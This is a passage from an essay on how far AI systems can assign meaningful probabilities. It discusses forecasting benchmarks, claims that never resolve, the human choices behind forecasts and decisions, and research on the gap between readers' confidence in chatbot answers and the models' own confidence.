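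The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". So people, like machines, sometimes copy someone else's number or start from it and adjust. If the superforecaster assigned 36%, it seems that a bot that reached the same figure in the same way assigned it too, unless assigning a figure also requires being accountable for it afterwards.

Copying can also hold a forecaster back. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. In its explanations, the system cited market-based trackers as an important source. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but the gain was small. If an event happens,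 a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 over a forecast of 90%, but it gets the worst possible score if the event doesn't happen.

Some kinds of forecast remain harder for AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters on these questions. Both people and AI models have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. One such miss is weak evidence, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander describes similar underestimates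 occurring every year.

### Claims that never resolve

All these scores depend on an answer arriving eventually. For many claims it never does.

Causal questions are one example. Suppose the Democrats win an election and the economy then shrinks. Voters may have chosen them because the economy was already in trouble, so we don't know whether their victory did any harm. To find out, we would need to see the same year with a different winner. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are addressing this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which lets them check causal forecasts. Skill in the game may not carry over to real elections.

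Historical claims allow a different kind of indirect check. We may never know whether Richard III ordered the murder of his two nephews in 1483, but historians have settled other old disputes when new documents or remains turned up, and we could test a person or a model on those. If the claims they held with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time, we would have some reason to trust their 70% confidence in a claim about Richard. This check still has the reference-class problem, because the disputes that get settled may be the ones that left good evidence behind.

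The evidence view has less difficulty here. If the two explanations start out equally likely, and a surviving letter is twice as likely to exist if Richard gave the order as if he did not, the probability that he gave it rises to two thirds. A model can do this calculation and suggest how much more likely the letter is under one explanation than the other, though historians may dispute its suggestion.

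Confidence in moral claims is harder to estimate because there is no set of moral questions with answers everyone accepts, against which estimates could be checked. Suppose somebody is 80% sure that it is wrong to eat meat. A model could estimate how many people agree and check its estimate with a survey, but its confidence would then be about the survey result rather than the moral claim. The evidence view applies only if arguments and intuitions count as evidence for moral truths, which philosophers dispute.

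Where there is nothing to estimate, de Finetti's account gives no clear meaning to the 80% either, because a bet that nobody can settle has no sensible price.

The argument from commitment is most plausible here. When no outcome can show that a number was wrong, we tend to judge the person who gave it by whether they live accordingly and can defend their view. We would doubt the 80% of someone who ate steak every night without unease. We can't apply this test to a chatbot that gives the same figure, because a chatbot doesn't eat. If an agent orders food for a household, we could at least check whether its choices fit its number.

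### What people still supply

Even when a bot produces a forecast without help, people have usually done some of the work beforehand. The Metaculus prompt gives the model a question, some background, the exact criteria for deciding the answer, and a summary of recent news gathered by another program. The people who wrote the prompt also included an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, which is advice about reference classes.

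Choosing the question matters as much as answering it. ForecastBench generates half its questions automatically by filling in templates with data such as share prices, and takes the rest from public platforms. Good Judgment asks decision-makers what they need to know, and argues that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a parlour game. A machine could ask them this too, but it can't decide for them what matters to them.

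People also decide what counts as a correct answer. "Will there be a ceasefire?" has no definite answer until somebody says whether a truce that lasts one night counts. Alexander complains that people keep getting caught out by such details in prediction markets. If a forecaster gives 30% to a lasting peace but the criteria count any pause in the fighting, her estimate may be good for a lasting peace but wrong for the question being scored.

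Finally, somebody has to decide how likely an event must be before it is worth acting on. Suppose it costs a farmer £500 to cover her harvest, and rain would destroy £5,000 of it. Covering the harvest pays whenever

$$p \times 5000 > 500$$

so she should cover it if the chance of rain, *p*, is above 10%. Her neighbour's harvest is worth only £1,000, so the neighbour's threshold is 50%. If the forecast is 30%, one should cover the harvest and the other should not, although they agree completely about the weather. Software could work out both thresholds, but only from what each farmer stands to lose. For decisions about health or war, people disagree about how to weigh the losses, and a more accurate probability won't settle that.

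Harford argues that people who receive only the number miss what a group learns by working through possible futures together, much as a student learns by drafting an essay. Forecasts can also change what they describe. If a trusted system announced a 90% chance that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. Publishing a probability can therefore do harm that calculating it does not, which is a good reason to make somebody answerable for the decision to publish.

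### What readers make of a model's confidence

Readers of a chatbot's answer also have to decide how much to believe it, usually without seeing a confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared 301 people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o answer trivia questions, and took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most could not have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to rely mainly on how the explanation sounded.

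With ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader used to a more reliable chatbot would have expected too much. The choice of questions can't easily explain the discrimination gap, because lowering every reader's expectations equally would not help them tell which answers were wrong.

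In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain. When the researchers looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, so that a low-confidence answer opened with uncertain language, both gaps narrowed.

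So the models' probabilities already contained the information readers needed, but the default explanations did not include it. Readers assigned confidence themselves, as people must according to the argument from commitment, but they would have judged better if they had started from the model's estimate. Words can convey only part of that estimate. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.
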